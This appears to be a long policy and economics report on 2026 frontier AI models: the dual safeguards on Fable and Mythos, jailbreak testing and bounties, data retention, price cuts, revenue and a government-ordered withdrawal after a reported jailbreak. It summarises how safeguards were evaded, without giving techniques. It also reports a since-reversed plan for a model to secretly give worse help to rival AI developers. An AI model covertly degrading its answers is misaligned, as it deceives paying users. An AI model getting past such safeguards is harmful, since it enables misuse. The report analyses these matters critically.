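When Anthropic ran hacking tests on Fable 5 with the fallback to Opus turned off, the model made no progress on any of them. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they would stop determined attackers.

Other tests did include attempts at evasion. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, plainly and with 30 publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards, and the model complied with none. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. They found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, which suggests that a skilled team with more time might succeed.

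Two outside organisations and the security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak, but it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much.

The blocks help only if the weaker model is much less useful to an attacker. In its system card for version 5.1, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reports that Mythos substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of the cybersecurity tests. Opus 5.5, the newest Opus model, is closer to Mythos. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, it scored 81.3% without safeguards, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic therefore can't limit its safeguards to its top model, and it now runs blocking classifiers on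 Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even Haiku 5.5.

The evidence of danger in biology is harder to interpret. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the newest system card's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours. In a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

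Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next level of biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have met that threshold. The exercise suggests that Mythos saves skilled people a lot of time but that their plans still have serious flaws. This supports some caution about biology, but it doesn't establish how broad the block should be.

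### Harmless biology questions

At first, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology questions. If someone asked about lab results, symptoms or biology homework, a weaker model might answer instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) admits that the company knew this would frustrate people. Anthropic chose such a broad block because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

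According to the launch figures, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the average is a poor guide to how often the safeguards triggered for biologists. It also counts correct blocks together with mistaken ones.

A classifier can't easily separate beneficial biology from harmful biology. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. A person with bad intentions can also describe dangerous work as ordinary research.

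In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from inside and outside experts. It then retrained the classifier on new examples made from these rules. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% figure doesn't measure how many dangerous requests it now misses.

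The change helped patients, students and doctors more than scientists. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, and Anthropic advises professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable. The substitute is now Opus 5, which is better than Opus 4.8, the model that received biology questions at launch.

Anthropic loosened the cybersecurity block in September. Customers can now use Fable to find flaws in source code, but not to write programs that exploit them. As a result, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Fable still hands off requests for penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission.

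Because Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their scores gives a rough measure of how much the safeguards reduce the model's usefulness to an honest customer. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific work, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The reduction seems modest for most technical work, but for exploit writing or virology, the customer loses nearly all of the advantage they are paying for.

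### Who can buy Mythos

An organisation that needs more than Fable allows can apply to one of two programmes:

| | Cyber Verification Program | Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| For | Teams that defend computer systems | Professional biologists and drug researchers |
| Models | Mythos, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| What changes | Looser cybersecurity safeguards | Looser biology safeguards, with all others still in place |

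In September, the cybersecurity programme covered only some Opus and Sonnet models, but by November it also covered Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September.

Security teams can also use Mythos indirectly through Claude Security, which Anthropic sells to companies to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. The product began running on Mythos 5.1 in September. Customers get some of Mythos's skill but can't send it whatever requests they like. OpenAI similarly preferred narrow applications of GPT-3 in 2020.

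Stolen credentials are a bigger problem when the account has fewer safeguards. Anthropic has seen attackers use the stolen credentials of business customers. A verification programme can check the organisation that applied, but can't guarantee that the same organisation is sending the requests a month later. Someone has to monitor how the account is used to notice the difference.

### Thirty days of stored prompts

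Anthropic stores prompts and answers for 30 days by default when customers use Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* applies this rule on every platform that offers the models, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The rule partly closes a gap in Amazon's 2025 terms, under which Bedrock did not store prompts by default.

The rule changed little for individual subscribers, since Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety. It mattered to businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their text. A hospital or law firm might need such an agreement to protect its patients or clients.

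Anthropic wants the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests, so a classifier that checks one message at a time may miss them. Stored text also helps the company investigate new jailbreaks and find harmless requests that it blocked by mistake. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log each time an employee views it, and to delete it after 30 days "in almost all cases".

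Business customers objected, and on 1 September Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps prompts and answers in cloud storage it controls, where automated monitoring runs on them. The customer's own staff do any human review by default. Anthropic worked on the system with more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), and planned to introduce it in phases from the autumn.

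In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. The classifiers could still check each request, but Anthropic gave up the longer record it had called necessary in June. These customers are probably lower-risk than the public, because Anthropic knows who they are. But thieves want their credentials, so the exception still weakened safety.

On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported that enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This is much better for privacy than sending everything to Anthropic, but it could make misuse harder to catch if the customer's staff are slow to review warnings or if one of them is misusing the model.

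### OpenAI's vetted models

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme covers GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model. The table lists rates per million tokens from November 2026.

| Vetted model | Input / output | Compared with the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Same as Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 | Twice GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | $10 / $50 | Same as GPT-6 Astra |

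A request with 100,000 uncached input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs $2.50 on GPT-6 Cyber and $1.00 on Mythos 5.2. OpenAI gives no reason on its price list for charging double for the cyber model. The model may cost more to run or supervise, or security companies may be willing to pay more. Vetting alone doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI also vets customers for Rosalind and charges them the ordinary GPT-6 Astra rate.

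The premium gives OpenAI a commercial reason to approve more security customers. Anthropic earns the same per token from Mythos as from Fable, so it has less to gain from approving a doubtful applicant. But a security company it rejects may buy GPT-6 Cyber instead.

A defender can't tell from the prices which model is better. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on a hacking test called CyScenarioBench, but the two scores come from different sets of tasks.

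### Who decides what is too dangerous

The strongest argument for selling one model under two sets of safeguards is that both simpler choices are worse. Anthropic could have limited the model to a few approved organisations, as it did in April, but then nobody else could have used it for programming or finance. Or it could have sold everyone the version with fewer safeguards and relied on catching attackers afterwards.

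Approved researchers do seem to benefit a lot from Mythos. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 chosen targets, an early step in making many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10% to 15%. Researchers outside the programme have to do this kind of work with a weaker model, which is a serious disadvantage if their project is harmless.

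Anthropic decides which users its safeguards restrict, and one early decision drew criticism. It disclosed in Fable 5's system card that the model would secretly give worse help to people who seemed to be developing leading language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling" and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "shockingly hostile".

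According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. It now tells users about these blocks, as it does with the others. Secretly weakening answers was much worse than openly refusing, because customers would have paid Fable's full price and could not have known to try another model. Critics could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the plan.

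The open version still involves a conflict of interest. Anthropic's documentation describes this category as help with developing competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Blocking such work might slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic from competitors, and customers can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision. The biology block is easier to defend because Anthropic loses sales when it turns biologists away.

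When OpenAI alone decided who could use GPT-3, Shevlane suggested giving such decisions to a neutral third party. The US government now partly fills that role for Mythos, but it is not neutral between countries. In September, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was consulting the government about admitting others. A security team at a German hospital would have had to use Fable's weaker fallback or buy from someone else, even if it had good reasons for wanting Mythos.

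## The price cuts of 2026 and what token sales earn

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices on most of their models. The law firm's contract question would have cost 5.8 cents on the smallest GPT-5.6 model in June, but only about half a cent on that model's successor by late September.

### The cuts from July to November

GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes: Sol (the largest), Terra and Luna. On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% to $2 for input and $12 for output, as announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The cuts came three weeks after launch, whereas price cuts often come months after, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

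The table gives rates per million tokens in the order input / cached input / output. Most of the August and September rates come from a timeline in blogger Max Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). The last column shows what the law firm's request (20,000 fresh input tokens, 80,000 cached and 5,000 output) costs at each set of rates.

| Date | New price | Replaces | Law firm's bill |
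|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna: $0.20 / $0.02 / $1.20 | Same model: $1 / $0.10 / $6 | 5.8¢ to 1.2¢ |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion: $4 / $0.40 / $20 | Same model: $5 / $0.50 / $30 | 29¢ to 21.2¢ |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1: $10 / $0.25 / $50 | Fable 5: $10 / $1 / $50 | 53¢ to 47¢ |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol: $2 / $0.20 / $10 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | 21.2¢ to 10.6¢ |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.01 / $0.50 | GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 1.2¢ to 0.5¢ |
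| 22 September | Opus 5.5: $4 / $0.20 / $20 | Opus 5: $5 / $0.50 / $25 | 26.5¢ to 19.6¢ |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol: $2 / $0.10 / $10 | GPT-6 Sol | 10.6¢ to 9.8¢ |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2: $8 / $0.20 / $40 | Fable 5.1 | 47¢ to 37.6¢ |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $0.40 / $40 | GPT-6 Astra: $10 / $1 / $50 | 53¢ to 39.2¢ |

Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June at an introductory price of $2 and $10 and made that price permanent on 10 August, whereas Google let its introductory Gemini 4 rates expire.

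Anthropic mostly cuts prices by releasing cheaper new versions of its models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) tracks daily prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers reach many companies' models through one account. No Anthropic model on the marketplace changed price between late August, when the record began, and the end of November. A company that has tested its software on Opus 5 therefore keeps paying the old rate until it tests and adopts Opus 5.5.

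### Did the models get cheaper to run?

OpenAI said it was passing on savings from greater efficiency. Under human supervision, GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips. This helped cut the cost of serving by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation over 15% more efficient. In an engineering post quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said Sol found calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel.

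These savings are too small to explain the Luna cut. If the two gains are separate and both apply in full to Luna, its cost fell to 0.8 ÷ 1.15, or about 70% of its earlier level, while its price fell to 20%. OpenAI mentioned other improvements, such as better routing of requests, without giving figures for them, so the true saving may have been larger. But it did not change Sol's standard price that day, even though the same engineering work had made Sol cheaper to run.

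Anthropic's explanation for its September cut is more plausible, because the cut was smaller. The company said Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and reduced the input and output rates by 20%. It didn't publish the cost of serving either model, so outsiders can't check whether it passed on all of the saving.

A company whose costs fall can cut its prices but doesn't have to. OpenAI could have kept Luna at $1 and $6 and taken the savings as profit if its customers had had no better alternative.

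### Rivals, switching and open weights

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have been watching each other. They released GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 within hours of each other on 22 September. Anthropic had cut Opus's cached rate to 5% of the input rate, and a week later OpenAI matched that percentage with GPT-6.1 Sol. In November the companies' top models had identical input and output rates. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Fortune that this was a price war that reduced both companies' ability to profit (Nolan 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

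Customers can switch between the two quite easily. Woolf points out that a programmer can try another model by changing a setting in a coding tool or one line in a request to OpenRouter. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in its profile *Anthropic* that many companies already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model that month. Customers also switch for reasons other than price. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

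Rivalry between two companies with similar costs would explain a series of modest cuts, but Woolf suggests that outside competition, especially from open-weight models, explains the 80% cut. In April the Chinese company DeepSeek had released V4 Flash at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. The law firm's request would cost 0.44 cents on V4 Flash if the model splits text into tokens the same way. Luna cost 13 times as much in June and 2.6 times as much after the July cut, and its replacement, GPT-6 Luna, cost 1.2 times as much.

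OpenAI's announcement included a chart of quality against cost per task. By Woolf's reading, Luna at its old price would have done worse on that chart than DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, also linked the cut to Chinese pricing.

The size of the cuts also supports this explanation. From June to November, the law firm's bill fell by 91% for Luna and its successor, and by 66% for the Sol models. It fell by only 26% to 29% for Opus, Fable and Astra, where customers had fewer good substitutes. Small models may also have had larger efficiency gains, and OpenAI hasn't published costs that would rule this out.

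American companies are using the Chinese alternatives. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). It names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and attributes the alternatives' appeal to low cost, easy customisation and good performance. These examples show that large customers have a real alternative, but they don't show how much of their spending has moved.

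The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Running the models in America addresses part of the concern. Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers the Chinese model Kimi K3 with US-only processing and no stored prompts, so customers' text need not go to China. That doesn't help if the model itself is the danger, for example if it writes code with hidden flaws. A ban would leave the affected companies with fewer cheap options, which would weaken the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices.

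Open-weight prices also go up. Of the 252 price changes that overfeed.news counted on OpenRouter in November, 242 were for open-weight models, and about half of all the changes were increases. Llama 3.3 70B, an older Meta model, rose from 10 to 59 cents per million input tokens. Several sellers may host the same open-weight model and adjust their prices often as they compete. A customer whose host raises the price can look for another host. With a closed model, the customer may find another reseller, but the developer still controls the supply.

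### How much a cheaper cache saves

Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's input and output rates but cost 75% less for cached input. Woolf infers that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper for programming agents. Anthropic reportedly estimated savings of about 25% for typical use and up to 45% for work that relied heavily on agents.

The saving depends on how much of the old bill was for cached input:

**saving = 75% × cached input's share of the bill**

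Anthropic's reported figures imply that cached input made up between a third and 60% of the bill, while Woolf's figures require it to have been at least 93%. He starts from the claim that cached tokens account for 96% to 99% of a coding agent's spending, but that is much more likely to be their share of the tokens it uses. On Fable 5, a cached token cost a tenth as much as a fresh input token and a fiftieth as much as an output token, so the few tokens that weren't cached accounted for much of the bill.

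The table applies the two sets of rates to a million tokens of different mixtures:

| Cached / fresh input / output | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 8% / 2% | $2.70 | $2.03 | 25% |
| 96% / 3% / 1% | $1.76 | $1.04 | 41% |
| 99% / 0.7% / 0.3% | $1.21 | $0.47 | 61% |
| 99% / 1% / none | $1.09 | $0.35 | 68% |

The last row shows an impossible best case, in which the agent writes nothing, and the saving is still below 70%. So the lower estimates are right for ordinary use, though an agent that rereads a long history and writes very little could save more than 45%.

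Opus 5.5's prices allow a second check. Anthropic said the model cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. Input and output rates fell by 20% and the cached input rate by 60%. If both models use the same number of tokens, a 40% saving means cached input made up about half of the old bill, which is within the range implied for Fable.

### Why bills rise while rates fall

Vercel, which routes requests to many developers' models, found that by October the average cost per token had dropped to 43% of its April level. Woolf reports that total spending through Vercel's service still rose. Customers must therefore have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April.

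Longer tasks are one reason. Because each turn resends the whole history, an agent's cached input grows much faster than the task. Suppose an agent runs on GPT-6.2 Astra and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model generates 250:

| | 100 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the stored history | $1.98 | $7.96 |
| Storing new text | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Output | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $3.98 | $11.96 |

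Doubling the length of the task triples the bill, so prices would have to fall by two-thirds for the longer task to cost what the shorter one did. Developers have been advertising how long their models can work alone. Anthropic, for example, says Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate over a thousand other agents.

A model can also use more tokens for the same task, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. Opus 4.7 cost 30% to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. An increase of that size would more than cancel a 20% price cut. OpenAI says in *The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) that with each generation since GPT-5 it has aimed to do longer tasks with fewer tokens.

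Cost per task also includes the cost of fixing failures. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per attempt and fails 10% of the time, while a weak one costs 10 cents and fails 30% of the time. If fixing a failure takes $10 of an employee's time, the strong model costs $2.00 per task on average and the weak one $3.10. If fixing a failure takes only $2 of that time, the weak model is cheaper, at 70 cents per task against $1.20.

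This partly explains why published comparisons disagree so much. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) estimates that a typical business task costs $2.56 with Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with the cheapest model, including the human time spent on failures. OpenAI says Luna beats Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99% less per task. The two comparisons used different tasks, and OpenAI was advertising its own model. Neither figure is much use to a company that hasn't measured how often each model fails at the company's own work and what a failure costs.

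Companies had started to worry about these bills before the summer. In June, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman called cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Many customers also avoided the most expensive model. In Ramp's billing data for July, quoted by Willison, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of spending on Anthropic's models and the cheaper Opus 4.8 for 28%.

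### What Anthropic earns from tokens

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. It added third-quarter results on 2 November. Sacra's summary gives these figures:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
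| Revenue per dollar spent on computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out the cost of employees' shares and some charitable donations. With those included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. About $2 billion of its costs were charges for matching donations, so it would have made an operating profit without them. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion was an accounting charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing.

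Usage-based charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. The 79% is the closest figure to the API's share of revenue, but it is probably too high. Large companies that give their staff Claude's apps pay for each seat and then pay API rates for what the staff use, so some of the 79% may come from people typing into a chat window.

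OpenAI has disclosed even less. It had also filed for a share sale by the middle of the year, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), but the filing was confidential, so the public can't learn from it how much of the company's revenue comes from its API and how much from ChatGPT.

The profit on a token is harder to work out. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue. That includes training and research as well as answering customers, and Sacra warns that it doesn't establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. But the computing used to answer customers can't have cost more than 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it cost 29 cents if half of the spending was for training and research.

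Before the public filing, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. In that quarter, Anthropic had 52% of its revenue left after paying for all its computing, including training. PitchBook's estimate therefore looks too low, unless Anthropic had large direct costs besides computing, such as payments to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

Anthropic blamed the weaker third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The price cuts mattered less, reducing revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, by the company's estimate. At the old prices and the same level of use, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. But Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the quarter and Fable 5.2 came out in November, so most of the effect of those cuts will appear in later results.

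The published figures also don't separate one model from another. Anthropic may make a large profit per token on Fable and almost none on Haiku, or the reverse. Without a breakdown by model, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the cuts brought prices close to cost or only reduced a very high margin.

### Does the need for revenue lead to wider access?

A company that cuts a price by 20% has to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same revenue. After an 80% cut, it has to sell five times as many. It might do this by accepting customers it would otherwise refuse, or by relaxing safeguards that put customers off.

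Anthropic has also agreed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year of 30 September, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it isn't short of money, but it has planned for revenue to keep growing quickly.

The best evidence that sales affect safeguards is that Anthropic compromised on its 30-day storage rule for Fable and Mythos after business customers objected. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the rule and disappointing Opus models among the likely reasons Anthropic did badly against OpenAI in the third quarter. Anthropic announced the compromise on the same day as the cheaper cache, and *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) treated both as responses to customers'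 complaints. Anthropic exempted eligible customers before its new system was ready, though it may believe that system is just as safe.

A company can also lose a lot of revenue by catching everyone who breaks its rules. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. That is more than its operating loss of $1.26 billion over the same period. The estimate combines different kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how much of the money came from dangerous use.

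Other evidence points the other way. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 during the price war with the same tier of cybersecurity, biology and AI-development safeguards as Fable 5.1. It also kept Mythos restricted, although it could have sold it to many more security companies. Its growth came largely from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A company in that position can increase its sales a great deal without accepting riskier customers.

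As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of its directors. This structure allows the company to turn down revenue for safety but doesn't specify how much. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

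Low prices widen access even when the rules stay the same. A million spam posts of 200 words each, or about 267 million output tokens, would have cost $16,000 on GPT-3's Davinci before its 2022 price cut. They cost about $133 on GPT-6 Luna, if its safeguards don't stop them. Low prices also leave less money for checking requests. A classifier that cost 5 cents per million tokens to run would use less than 1% of Fable 5.2's input price but half of GPT-6 Luna's, so a company in a price war has a strong reason to use lighter checks on its cheapest models.

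## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from using them without a licence, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. OpenAI had chosen to sell GPT-3 through an API partly so that it could restrict access later if people misused the model. In June the US government made Anthropic restrict access to its best model against the company's wishes.

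| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order inviting developers to give the government early access to new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes a licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
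| 30 June | Commerce drops the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Anthropic puts Fable 5 back on sale worldwide |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

### What the government ordered

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. They take effect immediately, with no public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees.

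American customers could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic told customers that its other models would keep working but did not name a replacement. The obvious choice for most customers was Opus 4.8, which was weaker but cost half as much.

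### The disputed jailbreak

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud providers, had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few simple ones that were already known.

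Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company gave the same task to eight other models, and all could produce the same demonstration. They included Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models.

If that is right, withdrawing Fable took very little away from attackers. But the evidence comes from the company the order hurt most, and it covers only the examples in Amazon's report. A skilled attacker might have got more out of the same jailbreak. A short pause was defensible while nobody knew how much the jailbreak could unlock. A ban based on nationality is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The order also kept Anthropic's foreign engineers away from the model the government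 wanted fixed.

### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's own AI testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment makes it harder to see why the original safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

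Anthropic also promised to give government officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

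Mythos 5 returned more gradually. The 26 June letter covered only named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. When Fable went back on sale, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Mythos partners, including those abroad.

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was, so one side could call the same jailbreak serious and the other trivial. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests were sound, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure.

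### What the withdrawal could and couldn't undo

The case is fairly conclusive evidence that a company can revoke API access. Within hours of one letter, nobody outside Anthropic could use the models, whether they had bought access directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier applied to every user.

Neither step is possible once a developer has published the weights. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng's argument that people share published weights around the world "in minutes", so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. The article compares this to a familiar argument against gun control, but still calls for a ban on dangerous open models. A ban could make a model less convenient to use by stopping American hosting companies from selling access, but it would do little to stop someone who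 already had a copy and the hardware to run it.

The withdrawal could not take back anything Fable had already written. Customers kept three days' worth of programs, reports and lists of software flaws, and anyone collecting answers to train another model kept those too. Anthropic's rule was to store prompts for 30 days, so it could search that period for other people using the same trick. API access has this advantage over published weights in addition to letting the developer switch the model off.

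The case also shows that a government can use a developer's control over access to a model. The argument for structured access was mostly about developers cutting off customers who broke their rules. Here the developer objected but had to comply. Because the model ran only where Anthropic allowed it, officials needed to write to just one company. That is useful if the officials are right about the danger, but a serious problem if they are mistaken or want to punish the company. Critics had some reason to suspect punishment, because Anthropic was already in court fighting the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk".

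### The costs to customers and researchers

In *Fable disappeared overnight*, Kew quotes the technology writer Janakiram MSV as saying that a business that had built automation on Fable 5 "lost its engine in an afternoon". That is true, but few businesses can have built much in the three days the model was available. The same order six months after release would have done far more damage.

Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had set back the cyber defences of US allies. Researchers who began an experiment on 10 June had to stop halfway. If the experiment involved programming or security, the results from July might not match the earlier ones, because the new classifier blocked more requests.

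Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the lasting damage is lost trust. They cite two responses to the ban: the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after it, and a Japanese developer advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertising may well have been a response, but GLM-5.2's training must have begun before the ban. The ban gave foreign customers another reason to switch to Chinese models, but many were already doing so. By the paper's own figures, Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% among the most popular models in 2026.

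Graylin and Rosenwasser are more convincing about the order's effect on staff. Up to 70% of technical employees at the leading American developers are foreign-born. The order didn't cover those who have become citizens or permanent residents, but a lasting ban on foreign nationals would still keep many engineers from working on their own company's best model.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

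OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to start with a small group instead, and that this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving them "customer by customer". The limit applied to all three sizes of the model, including Luna, the cheapest.

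OpenAI agreed to this reluctantly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those defending computer systems. The company called it a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process.

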